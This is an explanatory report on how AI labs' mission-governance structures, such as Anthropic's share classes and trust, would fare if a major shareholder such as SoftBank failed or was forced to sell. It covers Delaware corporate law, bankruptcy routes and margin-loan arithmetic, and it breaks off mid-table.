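# Insolvency, clawbacks and forced share sales: testing whether an AI lab's mission governance survives a shareholder's collapse

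## How AI labs separate ownership from control, and how a shareholder can fail

AI labs, the companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence systems, need more money than founders or donors can usually provide, so they sell shares. Shares ordinarily let investors choose the people who run the company. Some labs sell shares but give that power to a trust, a nonprofit or a company the founders own, so that investors cannot drop the lab's stated public purpose once it starts to cost them money. Mission governance is the set of rules and bodies meant to hold a lab to such a purpose when investors would prefer something else.

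Investors in an AI lab with mission governance agree to its terms when they buy shares. If one of them later goes bankrupt, defaults on a loan or is ordered to sell, someone who never agreed to those terms may decide where the shares go. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, owned Anthropic shares when it collapsed in 2022, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has borrowed against its stake in OpenAI. Whether mission governance survives a shareholder's failure depends partly on corporate law, which determines the rights attached to a share, and partly on insolvency law, which determines who may sell or transfer it.

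### What a share carries

A share gives its holder a set of rights against a company. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, and a rule about fractional shares in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lists the usual rights. Even the holder of a fraction of a share may vote, receive dividends and share in the company's assets if it winds up. The rights to dividends and leftover assets are economic rights, which determine how much money a holder gets. Voting rights determine who sits on the board of directors, which picks the chief executive and oversees the business.

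Large investors often negotiate additional rights by contract, such as the right to see the accounts, to buy into later funding rounds, or to buy another holder's shares on the terms an outsider has offered (a right of first refusal). These rights belong to whoever signed the contract and might not pass to someone who later buys the shares.

Delaware lets a company divide its stock into classes with full votes, limited votes or none. Snap, the social media company, has three: its widely held class A generally has no vote, class B has one vote a share and class C has ten. Of the companies that listed in the US in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).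 The Delaware Court of Chancery observed in *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023) that once a company issues non-voting stock, insiders can keep control however little of the company they own.

Suppose a lab has one million ordinary shares and a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits. An investor with 200,000 ordinary shares has 20% of the economic rights and just under 10% of the votes. If that investor fails, a buyer of the whole block gets the same rights. A buyer of every ordinary share would be entitled to all of the lab's profits but would still lose any vote that the special share's holder opposed.

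Delaware law lets a company make one class of stock convert into another when a specified event occurs, such as a sale. For instance, Anthropic's non-voting stock generally becomes voting stock when its holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing on the stock market. Counting only the votes a shareholder has today can therefore miss votes that a forced sale would create.

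The other complication is that holders of non-voting stock can usually still vote on some matters. Delaware gives each class a separate vote on a charter amendment that would adversely change the class's own "powers, preferences, or special rights". Holders of non-voting stock in Fox and Snap relied on that rule when the companies amended their charters to shield officers from certain damages claims. They argued that the power to sue is one of every shareholder's three basic powers, along with voting and selling, and that the amendments took it away. In *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (Seitz 2024), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument because the ability to sue comes with owning stock in general and is not a special power of any class. A buyer of non-voting shares therefore gets only a narrow veto over charter amendments.

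### Holding directors to a mission

A Delaware public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires them to balance the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

Hardly anyone can enforce this duty. Directors do not owe it to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit, and a decision satisfies it if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved the decision. Only shareholders may sue to enforce it, and only if together they own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and at that price about 24,100 shares would be enough. A bankrupt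 investor's estate, or whoever buys from it, could easily hold that many, but would have little reason to sue to make the company give more weight to its mission and less to profit.

The public benefit corporation form gives directors room to resist a high bidder. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control of itself, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders, which lawyers call the Revlon duty after a 1986 case. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* that directors of public benefit corporations have no such duty. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe it as the first written decision on the point. The ruling protects a lab's board in its decisions about the lab, but it doesn't restrain a shareholder, or a shareholder's creditors,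 from selling a stake to the highest bidder, because the balancing duty falls only on directors.

When Anthropic announced its own arrangement in 2023, it gave a further reason for thinking the public benefit corporation form too weak. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors still answer to people with a financial stake even if the law permits them to weigh the public interest. Some labs therefore have a controlling body, which is a trust, nonprofit or founders' company that can appoint most of the directors or outvote other shareholders. Anthropic has two, a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board and a founders' company with 50.1% of the general vote. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, which OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes as a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the nonprofit.

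If an investor goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot seize the controlling stock held by a trust of this sort, because no investor owns that stock. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the lawyers set up Anthropic's trust as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim and has no particular beneficiaries, and that its shares carry almost no financial claim. Companies controlled by their founders are a harder case, since founders can go bankrupt too.

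### Short of cash, or insolvent

A shareholder can own far more than it owes and still be unable to pay its debts on time. For example, an investment company might have $10 billion of lab shares and $200 million in cash, and owe $6 billion, of which $1 billion is due this month. It must borrow or sell something quickly. If the shares then lose half their value, the company has $5.2 billion of assets against $6 billion of debt, and it is insolvent on the balance-sheet test that US bankruptcy law mostly uses. In many other legal systems, a company can also be insolvent because it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, and this company might have been insolvent on that test before the share price fell.

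The distinction between a cash shortage and formal insolvency matters because it affects who is in charge. A company that is merely short of cash still has its own managers, who choose what to sell and remain answerable for the contracts they signed with the lab, though they may sell badly and in a hurry. Once a formal insolvency case begins, everything the company owns is gathered into an insolvency estate to pay its creditors. Creditors who meet certain conditions can file the petition themselves, even if the managers don't want it.

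US business bankruptcies come in two main kinds. In a liquidation, under chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee sells the company's property, pays creditors from the proceeds, and the company ceases to exist. In a reorganisation, under chapter 11, the company tries to stay in business while it renegotiates its debts. Either kind can lead to the sale of a company's lab shares. A reorganising company may well sell them to raise money, and the U.S. Courts' guide *Chapter 11* notes that a chapter 11 plan may itself be a plan to liquidate.

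The person who disposes of the shares differs from case to case, and so do that person's duties.

| Who acts | When | Whom that person serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debtor in possession (the company under its own management) | Chapter 11, unless the court orders a trustee | The estate and its creditors |
| Trustee | Every chapter 7 case; chapter 11 for causes such as fraud or gross mismanagement | The estate and its creditors |
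| Liquidator | Winding-up in England, the Cayman Islands and similar systems | The creditors as a body, then shareholders if anything remains |
| Receiver | When a court, or in some countries a lender, puts someone in charge of particular property | The court and those with a claim on the property, or chiefly the lender |
| Secured lender | After a default on a loan backed by the shares | Itself, though it must sell fairly and return any surplus |

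When existing managers stay on as debtor in possession, Goss (1991) writes in *Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code*, the directors and officers must act as a fiduciary for the creditors, which means they have a legal duty to put the creditors' interests ahead of their own. A committee, ordinarily made up of the creditors with the seven largest unsecured claims, consults with management and can investigate its conduct.

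Nobody in the table owes a duty to the lab, its controlling body or its public purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022) names two central aims of US bankruptcy law: a fresh start for debtors and the greatest total return to creditors. A trustee who sells lab shares to the highest bidder is therefore doing the job properly, whatever that bidder thinks of AI safety.

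### Four routes for shares and money

The most visible route is a sale in bankruptcy. A company in chapter 11 can keep selling property in the ordinary course of its business, but any other sale of estate property, known as a section 363 sale after the part of the Bankruptcy Code that governs it, normally requires notice and court approval. For most holders, selling a large stake in an AI lab would fall outside the ordinary course. The notice and hearing give the lab some warning and a chance to object.

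A lender can take a shareholder's shares without going to court, even if the shareholder is solvent. In a pledge, a shareholder grants shares as security for a loan, and the lender may take or sell them if the shareholder defaults. A margin loan is secured on shares and requires more collateral or repayment if their value falls. Lenders measure this risk with the loan-to-value ratio, which is the debt divided by the current value of the collateral. If the investment company above had borrowed $3 billion against its $10 billion of shares, the ratio would start at 30% and reach 60% if the share price halved. The lender might then demand cash that the company does not have.

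A bankruptcy petition triggers an automatic stay, which suspends foreclosures and other collection by creditors. A secured lender can ask the court to lift the stay, for example when the debts secured by the shares exceed their value and the borrower does not need them to reorganise. What happens to the shares may therefore depend on whether the borrower files before the lender sells them.

Governments and courts can force a sale even when the shareholder is financially healthy. A national-security agency may decide that a foreign investor should not own part of a lab, a competition authority may make a merger conditional on selling a stake, and a court may order the seizure of shares to satisfy a judgment. Such orders usually come with a deadline, which leaves the shareholder little time.

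A clawback is a legal action by an insolvency estate to recover money or property that the debtor transferred before it failed. The U.S. Courts guide says this generally covers transfers made within 90 days before the bankruptcy petition, or within a year for transfers to insiders such as directors and officers. State laws that the estate can also use often reach back further. A lab that took an investment or a grant from a company that later collapsed may have to defend the payment in court after spending the money, and could lose cash even if its shareholdings don't change.

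In all four routes, the failure or legal trouble starts with a shareholder, and the lab's charter and board stay in place. The lab's own insolvency is a separate problem, because then the lab's creditors, not a shareholder's, have the leverage. Even a cash shortage can shift control of a mission-bound company when none of its shareholders has failed. MPower Financing, the public benefit corporation in the *Drakes Landing* case, risked breaching the minimum-cash terms of its loans in early 2025. Its independent directors checked the market and then approved financing from two existing lenders that allowed those lenders to increase their share of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims.

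### What an assessor has to find out

Anyone judging a lab's mission governance, such as a regulator, a prospective investor or a member of the controlling body, can ask the following five questions in order, since each answer narrows the next question.

1. Who could fail? The search has to go beyond the registered holders to the people and companies that own them. In an indirect transfer, the owner of the company that holds the shares changes while the registered holder stays the same.
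2. What passes to a buyer? Economic rights normally do. Votes, board seats and contractual rights need checking one by one, along with any votes that appear only on a sale.
3. Who chooses the buyer? It may be the holder's managers, a trustee, a lender or an owner facing a government deadline. The lab may have a say of its own through a transfer restriction, a rule in a charter or contract that limits who may acquire shares or requires consent to a sale.
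4. What can an estate recover from the lab? This covers investments, grants and any other payments that the failed shareholder made to it, and whether the lab still has the cash to repay them.
5. Which protections hold? A promise that binds a willing seller may be worth much less against a bankruptcy trustee, or against a lender who never signed it.

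## Finding the shareholders who could be forced to sell

To work out which shareholders could fail, an assessor first needs a list of them. US securities rules require anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of a listed lab's voting stock to disclose it, so part of that list is public. For a private lab, outsiders have to piece the list together from funding announcements, investors' accounts and press reports.

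OpenAI is still private, but the names of its largest shareholders are public. In February 2026 IFR, a trade publication on capital markets, ranked SoftBank as the third-largest shareholder with 11%, behind the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. A funding round the next month valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The round's main investors were Amazon with $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank with $30 billion each, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

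The assessor then has to find out who owns each holder. SoftBank keeps its OpenAI shares in Vision Fund 2, and SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, directly owns 17% of the fund, according to *Softbank Posts 4th Straight Quarterly Profits on OpenAI Gains*. Son's personal debts therefore matter as well as SoftBank's. Investors that have promised money but not yet paid it also belong on the list, even if their current stakes are small.

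### What makes a holder fragile

Most of the facts needed to judge a holder are in its accounts, its loan announcements and the reports of credit rating agencies.

| What to find out | Why it matters | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total debt, including subsidiaries' loans | Creditors come before shareholders | The holder's headline debt ratio leaves some loans out |
| When the debt falls due | A solvent company can still run out of cash | A large loan is due within a year and only new borrowing can repay it |
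| Credit rating and outlook | They affect whether the holder can borrow again, and at what price | The rating is below investment grade, or the agency expects to cut it |
| Share of its wealth in this lab | Bad news about the lab weakens the holder too | Halving the stake's value would break the holder's own debt limits |
| Pledges and price triggers | A lender may act long before any bankruptcy | A fall in the lab's valuation lets lenders demand cash |
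| Whether a fund holds the shares | A fund must sell its holdings or distribute them when it ends | The fund ends before the lab is likely to list |
| Money still promised to the lab | The lab may already have planned to spend it | The holder must borrow to pay each instalment |

A simple rule can turn these facts into a fragility rating. A shareholder's fragility is high if it cannot make the coming year's payments without selling assets or borrowing again, and if a fall in the lab's value would itself force it to find cash. Its fragility is medium if only one of these is true and low if neither is. The rule is crude, but it separates investors who would only lose money in a bad year from those who might have to sell.

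### How SoftBank paid for its OpenAI stake

SoftBank has published many of the relevant dates and amounts. It had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI by February 2026, more than two-thirds of it after September 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank raised much of the cash in the last quarter of 2025. IFR counted $6.1 billion of bonds, a $6.5 billion short-term loan and $9.1 billion of additional margin loans backed by shares in SoftBank's mobile business and in Arm, the chip designer it controls. SoftBank also sold all its Nvidia shares and $12.7 billion of its stake in T-Mobile.

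On February 27, 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, in equal instalments on April 1, July 1 and October 1. A month later, mainly to fund this investment, it signed a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists five lenders (JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three large Japanese banks) and a due date of March 25, 2027. The lenders took no collateral, and SoftBank planned to repay them from "existing assets and other financing measures".

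A Hong Kong loans banker told IFR that lenders expected SoftBank to repay them soon by issuing bonds or arranging longer-term loans. The banker said they had also considered that SoftBank could borrow against other assets while OpenAI moved towards a stock market listing.

SoftBank drew $10 billion from the bridge loan on April 1 and paid the first instalment the same day, as SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) shows. It did the same for the second instalment on July 1, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). In all, it drew $30 billion of the $40 billion.

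SoftBank repaid the loan six months early. SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) set September 15 for repayment of the remaining $25.9 billion. The week before, SoftBank had closed a two-year loan of $11.87 billion with about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). It had also borrowed $10 billion in August, bringing the new loans to $21.87 billion, so it probably postponed much of its debt rather than reducing it. The postponement still matters to OpenAI because debt due in 2028 cannot force a sale in March 2027.

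SoftBank then paid the October instalment. *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) reports that this brought SoftBank's total investment to $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI.

### Why banks balked at unlisted shares

SoftBank took four months to arrange the $10 billion loan it signed in August. It approached lenders in April for a margin loan on its OpenAI shares, but the two sides could not agree on what the shares were worth (The Next Web, *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*, 2026). SoftBank cut its target to $6 billion in May, and the talks then stalled. In July it asked for $10 billion again, this time offering the banks a corporate guarantee (Stanciuc, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*, 2026).

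SoftBank had borrowed this way much more easily in 2018, when ten banks lent it $8 billion against its shares in Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Alibaba's shares traded in New York, so lenders could see the price every day and could have sold the shares the morning after a default. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, and its $852 billion valuation came from a single funding round. Prices in the private trades that followed were mostly below that valuation. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that sellers outnumbered buyers by about five to one on some trading venues. A bank trying to sell several billion dollars of shares into that market would have pushed the price down further.

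Lenders also had to consider that SoftBank would be most likely to default after a collapse in the value of AI companies, when the OpenAI shares they might need to sell would be worth least. SoftBank's other borrowing added to this risk, because a bank with a claim on the OpenAI shares could expect less help from the rest of the group.

SoftBank Group's guarantee deals with part of the problem. The borrower in a margin loan is often a subsidiary with few other assets, so without a guarantee from the parent company, lenders bear the loss if the shares sell for less than the debt. With the guarantee, SoftBank Group owes them the difference. This gives lenders less reason to rush to sell OpenAI shares, but it turns a fall in OpenAI's value into a claim on SoftBank's other assets. Because OpenAI makes up so much of SoftBank's wealth, that fall would also weaken the guarantee just when lenders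 need it.

Reports conflict on whether SoftBank pledged the shares. Hoffman (2026), in *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets*, wrote in August that the OpenAI stake was the collateral, and that many of the lenders had already helped SoftBank buy it. Singh, writing in November, says that SoftBank did not formally pledge the shares and that the stated collateral is the borrower's cash account. Under the terms he describes, SoftBank may have to add cash or repay the loan if the OpenAI shares suffer a large fall in value. His account is later and more detailed, and it fits SoftBank's careful phrase, a "loan using OpenAI shares". If he is right, a default would not by itself give the banks OpenAI shares, though SoftBank might still have to sell some to raise the cash.

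### A hypothetical margin call

Suppose an investor borrows $10 billion against lab shares worth $40 billion. The lender can demand cash (a margin call) once the loan-to-value ratio reaches 40%, and can sell the shares once it reaches 50%.

| Value of the shares | Fall from the start | Loan-to-value ratio | What the lender can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 billion | None | 25% | Nothing |
| $25 billion | 37.5% | 40% | Demand cash |
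| $20 billion | 50% | 50% | Sell the shares |

Each step occurs after a fall of 1 − (starting ratio ÷ trigger ratio). For the margin call, that is 1 − 25/40, or 37.5%.

The investor would have to repay $3.75 billion to bring the ratio back to 25% after the margin call. If it could not, and the block's value kept falling to $20 billion, the lender would have to sell $6.7 billion of shares, a third of the block, to restore the same ratio. If buyers insisted on a 20% discount, the lender would have to sell $9.1 billion of shares, or 45% of the block. The discount therefore increases both the investor's loss and the number of shares the lender has to sell.

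When a loan is secured on listed shares, the loan-to-value ratio usually passes 40% before it reaches 50%, which gives the investor some time to find cash. An unlisted lab's valuation may stay the same for months and then change all at once. If a new funding round valued the lab 55% lower, the ratio would jump from 25% to nearly 56%, and the lender could demand cash and sell shares on the same day.

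SoftBank's $10 billion loan was safer at the start. At the $852 billion valuation, its stake was worth roughly $110 billion, so the loan was about 9% of that. Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors, one of SoftBank's harshest critics, thinks OpenAI may be worth no more than $300 billion. Even then, the stake would be worth $39 billion and the loan would be about 26% of it, provided the whole stake counted as collateral. The larger danger comes from SoftBank's other debts, which lenders could also call in during a general fall in AI shares.

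### Could SoftBank run short of cash?

At the end of June, SoftBank's net debt was 13% of the value of its holdings, which its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, called "very safe" and possibly "too safe", according to AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call* (2026). SoftBank's policy is to keep that ratio below 25% in normal times and to hold enough cash to repay the bonds maturing in the next two years. In June it had ¥2.3 trillion of cash and ¥1.5 trillion of those bonds to repay.

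S&P and lenders have shown some confidence in SoftBank. In July the rating agency raised its outlook on the company from negative to stable and kept its rating at BB+, one step below investment grade (Eastmoney, *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级*, 2026). SoftBank's September loan raised $11.87 billion, above its $10 billion target, but its shares fell by as much as 13% in an AI selloff the following Monday (Stanciuc, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, 2026).

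The critics' first complaint is that SoftBank's ratio leaves out margin loans on the shares of companies it has invested in, which S&P includes. S&P put the ratio at 33% at the end of March, while SoftBank put it at 17%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (2026). S&P expected its figure to drop to between 20% and 25% by June because Arm's share price had risen. The expected improvement therefore depended heavily on Arm's share price, which could fall again.

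The limits are also voluntary. According to SoftBank Group's record of an investor call early in 2026, Goto said the limits were "not covenants". A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement that lenders can enforce, so SoftBank could go over 25% without breaking one.

The two-year rule covers bonds but not bank loans or promised investments. In June, SoftBank's cash exceeded those bonds by ¥0.8 trillion, or about $5 billion. By then it had committed $18.5 billion to investments it had not yet paid for, including the last $10 billion for OpenAI. The spare cash could not cover all of them, so SoftBank had to borrow or sell something.

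Anvarzadeh warned that a sharp drop in the value of SoftBank's assets "could mean a liquidity squeeze", since its debts, including a $20 billion margin loan on its Arm shares, would stay the same size. S&P's Makiko Yoshimura was comfortable with Arm's credit but called OpenAI's "very weak".

A rough calculation shows how close SoftBank is to the 25% limit. In August, Goto estimated that its holdings, less debt, were worth ¥58.3 trillion, down from ¥72.3 trillion at the end of June. If its net debt is ¥14 trillion (the June figure plus investments it had yet to pay for), the ratio of net debt to holdings is about 19% on SoftBank's own measure. If OpenAI's value then fell to Anvarzadeh's $300 billion and nothing else changed, the ratio would rise to about 23%. It would reach 25% if everything else SoftBank owns also lost around 9% of its value.

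SoftBank could therefore survive a collapse in OpenAI's value alone, though it would have little room left under its own policy. But OpenAI's value is unlikely to collapse alone, because investors would probably mark down Arm and SoftBank's other AI holdings at the same time. SoftBank would then also need cash for its margin loan on Arm.

SoftBank lost ¥1.115 trillion ($7.02 billion) in the three months to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years (Morningstar, *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss*, 2026). About half of that came from a $3.7 billion charge on power equipment for US data centres. SoftBank's shares had by then lost about a third of their value in a year (Kageyama, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, 2026). On November 25 they fell another 15% to ¥2,692, the lowest since July 2025 (Morningstar,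 *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year*, 2026).

A falling share price makes it more expensive for SoftBank to raise money from new shareholders, but it doesn't make the company insolvent. SoftBank's accounts also depend on OpenAI's valuation holding up. At the end of September they valued the OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion, against a cost to date of $54.6 billion. That is about 27% of the net value Goto gave in August.

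By the rule above, SoftBank's fragility was high in the summer of 2026, because it had to replace a bridge loan and find the money for an instalment, and it had a loan whose terms depended on OpenAI's value. Paying off the bridge loan and the last instalment probably lowered its fragility to medium. SoftBank still has the loan tied to OpenAI's value, and another fall in Arm's shares could make its fragility high again.

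### Harm before any vote changes hands

A shareholder in financial difficulty can hurt a lab without selling any shares, most directly by missing a payment it has promised. Suppose a lab has $12 billion in cash and spends $2 billion a month more than it earns. It can last six months, or 11 if an investor pays a promised $10 billion. If the investor defaults, the lab has five fewer months to find a replacement. It could sue, but if the investor is bankrupt, the lab would normally join the other unsecured creditors and might recover little.

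OpenAI ran this risk for most of 2026. If the banks had refused to release the July money, SoftBank would have had to find $10 billion elsewhere at once or fail to pay. SoftBank has now paid all three instalments, but OpenAI still depends on it for buildings and power. Singh reports that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is expected to build and run an eight-gigawatt data-centre complex in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. If SoftBank ran short of money and delayed the project, OpenAI could lack computing capacity it had counted on.

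A distressed sale can also lower the lab's valuation, because the next investor will point to the discounted price. The lab will then have to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Raising $20 billion gives new investors 2.4% of the company if the existing business is worth $800 billion, but 4.8% if it is worth $400 billion. Staff who hold shares also lose money, and some may leave for a competitor.

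These problems affect mission governance because the lab needs cash. A board with two years of money can turn down an investor who wants a board seat, a veto over safety spending or an earlier release date, but with three months of money it may have to agree, as MPower Financing's directors did when they let two lenders take most of its common stock. The lab can end up accepting conditions it would have refused a year earlier, even if its controlling body keeps all its votes.

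An assessor should therefore compare the money investors have committed but not yet paid with the lab's cash and monthly losses, and check which commitments each investor can pay without borrowing. A lab that would run out of money within a year if one investor defaulted has a governance problem, even if that investor owns no voting shares.

### Investors that can pay from their own cash

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are much less likely to sell a lab's shares under pressure from creditors. The large technology companies pay for much, and perhaps most, of their AI spending with cash from their own businesses, as Martin Peers of The Information pointed out when SoftBank disclosed the August loan. SoftBank had paid for its first $54.6 billion of OpenAI shares with loans and asset sales. If OpenAI's value halved, Microsoft would report a large loss on its investment, but its software and cloud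 businesses would still bring in enough to pay its debts.

Under the rule above, all three would rate low. Nvidia also has plenty of cash, but it deserves a closer look because AI developers buy so many of its chips. A slump that reduced the value of its OpenAI shares would probably also reduce its chip sales.

A low rating covers only the risk that creditors force a sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also put pressure on labs because they sell them computing power, and a competition authority might one day order one of them to give up a stake. They are also among the few companies that could buy a holding worth $100 billion at short notice, so if SoftBank had to sell its OpenAI shares quickly, the most likely buyers would include OpenAI's own suppliers and competitors.

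## Working out which powers pass to a buyer

Someone who buys an investor's shares may have more power over the lab than the investor had, or much less. Voting rights usually pass with the shares, but a right to see the lab's accounts usually depends on a contract that the buyer never signed, and some powers end when a particular person leaves. An assessor therefore has to read both the charter, which creates the classes of stock, and the lab's agreements with its investors.

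Delaware companies file their charters with the state, so anyone can order a copy. A company's other agreements usually stay private until it lists. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that outsiders could read Anthropic's charter but not the agreement that governed its trust. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed to list its shares and published 33 exhibits. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), these include the charter and bylaws, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the trust and founder agreements. Anthropic blacked out parts of the commercial contracts, including prices and revenue targets.

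### Reading the charter and the contracts

| Power | Where to look | Does a buyer usually get it? | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General vote | Charter | Yes | Whether the shares gain or lose votes on a sale |
| Class veto | Charter and state law | Yes, if the shares stay in the same class | How much of the class the seller owned |
| Right to elect a director | Charter or voting agreement | Yes if it belongs to the class, usually no if it belongs to a named investor | Whether the holder must keep a minimum stake |
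| Information rights | Investors' rights agreement | Only if the agreement lets the seller assign them | Whether it excludes competitors |
| Proxy over someone else's shares | A document the shareholder signed | Not automatically | Whether the wording binds later owners |
| Power tied to a person or job | Charter or founders' agreement | No | Which event ends it |

Before Anthropic listed, its common shareholders elected two directors, its voting preferred shareholders as a class elected one and its trust elected four, according to loops. Someone who bought voting preferred shares would therefore have gained a say in choosing the preferred shareholders' director. That director had some influence, because existing investors got protection against dilution from certain new stock issues, such as an employee option plan, unless the director approved them. The separate seat ended with the listing,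 and a general shareholder vote now elects all three directors whom the trust does not choose.

Contracts can give an investor more leverage than its shares do. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven companies bought $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside Anthropic's public offering, and that five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google had also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing, subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that remained after it bought shares in the private sale. Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period".

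A company that bought Google's shares in Anthropic would not normally take over Google's financing agreement, so it would have less leverage over Anthropic than Google has now. Google would keep much of its leverage even after selling every share. An assessor who looked only at the shares would miss both effects.

Limits on an investor can also bind only that investor. Rijo reports that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Amazon owned 14.6% after the listing, so by then the cap either covered only some of its shares or no longer applied. If such a cap appears only in a contract with one investor, it does not stop a buyer of that investor's shares from exceeding it.

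A proxy is authority to vote someone else's shares. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given irrevocable proxies to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If one of the charities failed and had to sell, the buyer would probably want to vote the shares itself. Under Delaware law, a proxy stays irrevocable only while its holder has a sufficient interest in the shares or the company. A buyer may also take the shares free of the proxy unless the proxy's wording clearly binds later owners. The number of votes at stake could grow because Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company.

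### Anthropic's five classes of stock

After its November 2026 listing, Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Class A and Class N carry a claim on profits, and the other three exist only to distribute votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | What happens on a sale or departure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders and the founders, among others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | The buyer gets the same votes |
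| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | It generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | It has no expiry date |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | It ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days |
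| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | Holders lose it if they join a rival |

The trust's majority on the board and the founders' majority in the general vote are separate powers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding them together as if they were percentages of the same vote. The founders' majority elects three directors and normally decides the other matters put to shareholders generally, while the trust's single share elects the other four directors and doesn't count in the general vote.

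The founders' 50.1% is also fixed. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the new holders split the same 49.9% with the old ones, so the founders can't lose control in the usual way, through gradual dilution as the company raises money. Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote.

Two events can weaken the founders' control. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If founders leave until fewer than three remain in their company, the share expires 90 days later and Class A holders have the whole general vote. A founder's bankruptcy raises further questions, which belong with the discussion of the controlling body's insolvency.

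A shareholder's failure does not change how the trust chooses its members, how long they serve or what powers they have. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. The sitting trustees fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their influence comes mainly from the directors they pick.

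### How a sale creates votes

Class N is the part of Anthropic's structure that a forced sale would change, because of the conversion rule in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, all in Class N. If a competition authority ordered Amazon to sell, the buyers would get votes on general matters that Amazon never had.

The clause makes business sense because a partner selling Class N shares can offer buyers the same listed stock that everyone else trades, so it should get a better price than it would for an unlisted, non-voting class. But the clause also makes a list of today's voters incomplete, because the partners' neutrality lasts only as long as they keep their shares.

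To work out how many votes a sale would create, divide the stake sold by all the stock that would have votes afterwards:

buyers' share of Class A = stake sold ÷ (100% − stock that remains non-voting)

If Google's 13.4% were the only stock left without votes, the buyers of Amazon's stake would hold 14.6 ÷ 86.6, or 16.9%, of Class A. Class A has 49.9% of the general vote while the founders' share exists, so the buyers would have 8.4% of that vote.

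These figures are slightly too low because Amazon and Google are not the only holders of Class N. The Public Benefit Fund, a charitable fund that Anthropic set up, has 846.8 million of these shares, which Lichtenberg puts at roughly 5% of the company. The other six buyers in the private sale spent about $16 billion, or roughly 1% of the company at the $83 offer price. Subtracting both leaves a denominator of about 80.6%. The banks that sold the offering also exercised an option to buy extra Class A shares, which adds nearly one percentage point to the denominator. The buyers would then hold about 18% of Class A.

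| Who sells | Buyers' share of Class A | General vote while the founders' share exists | General vote after it expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
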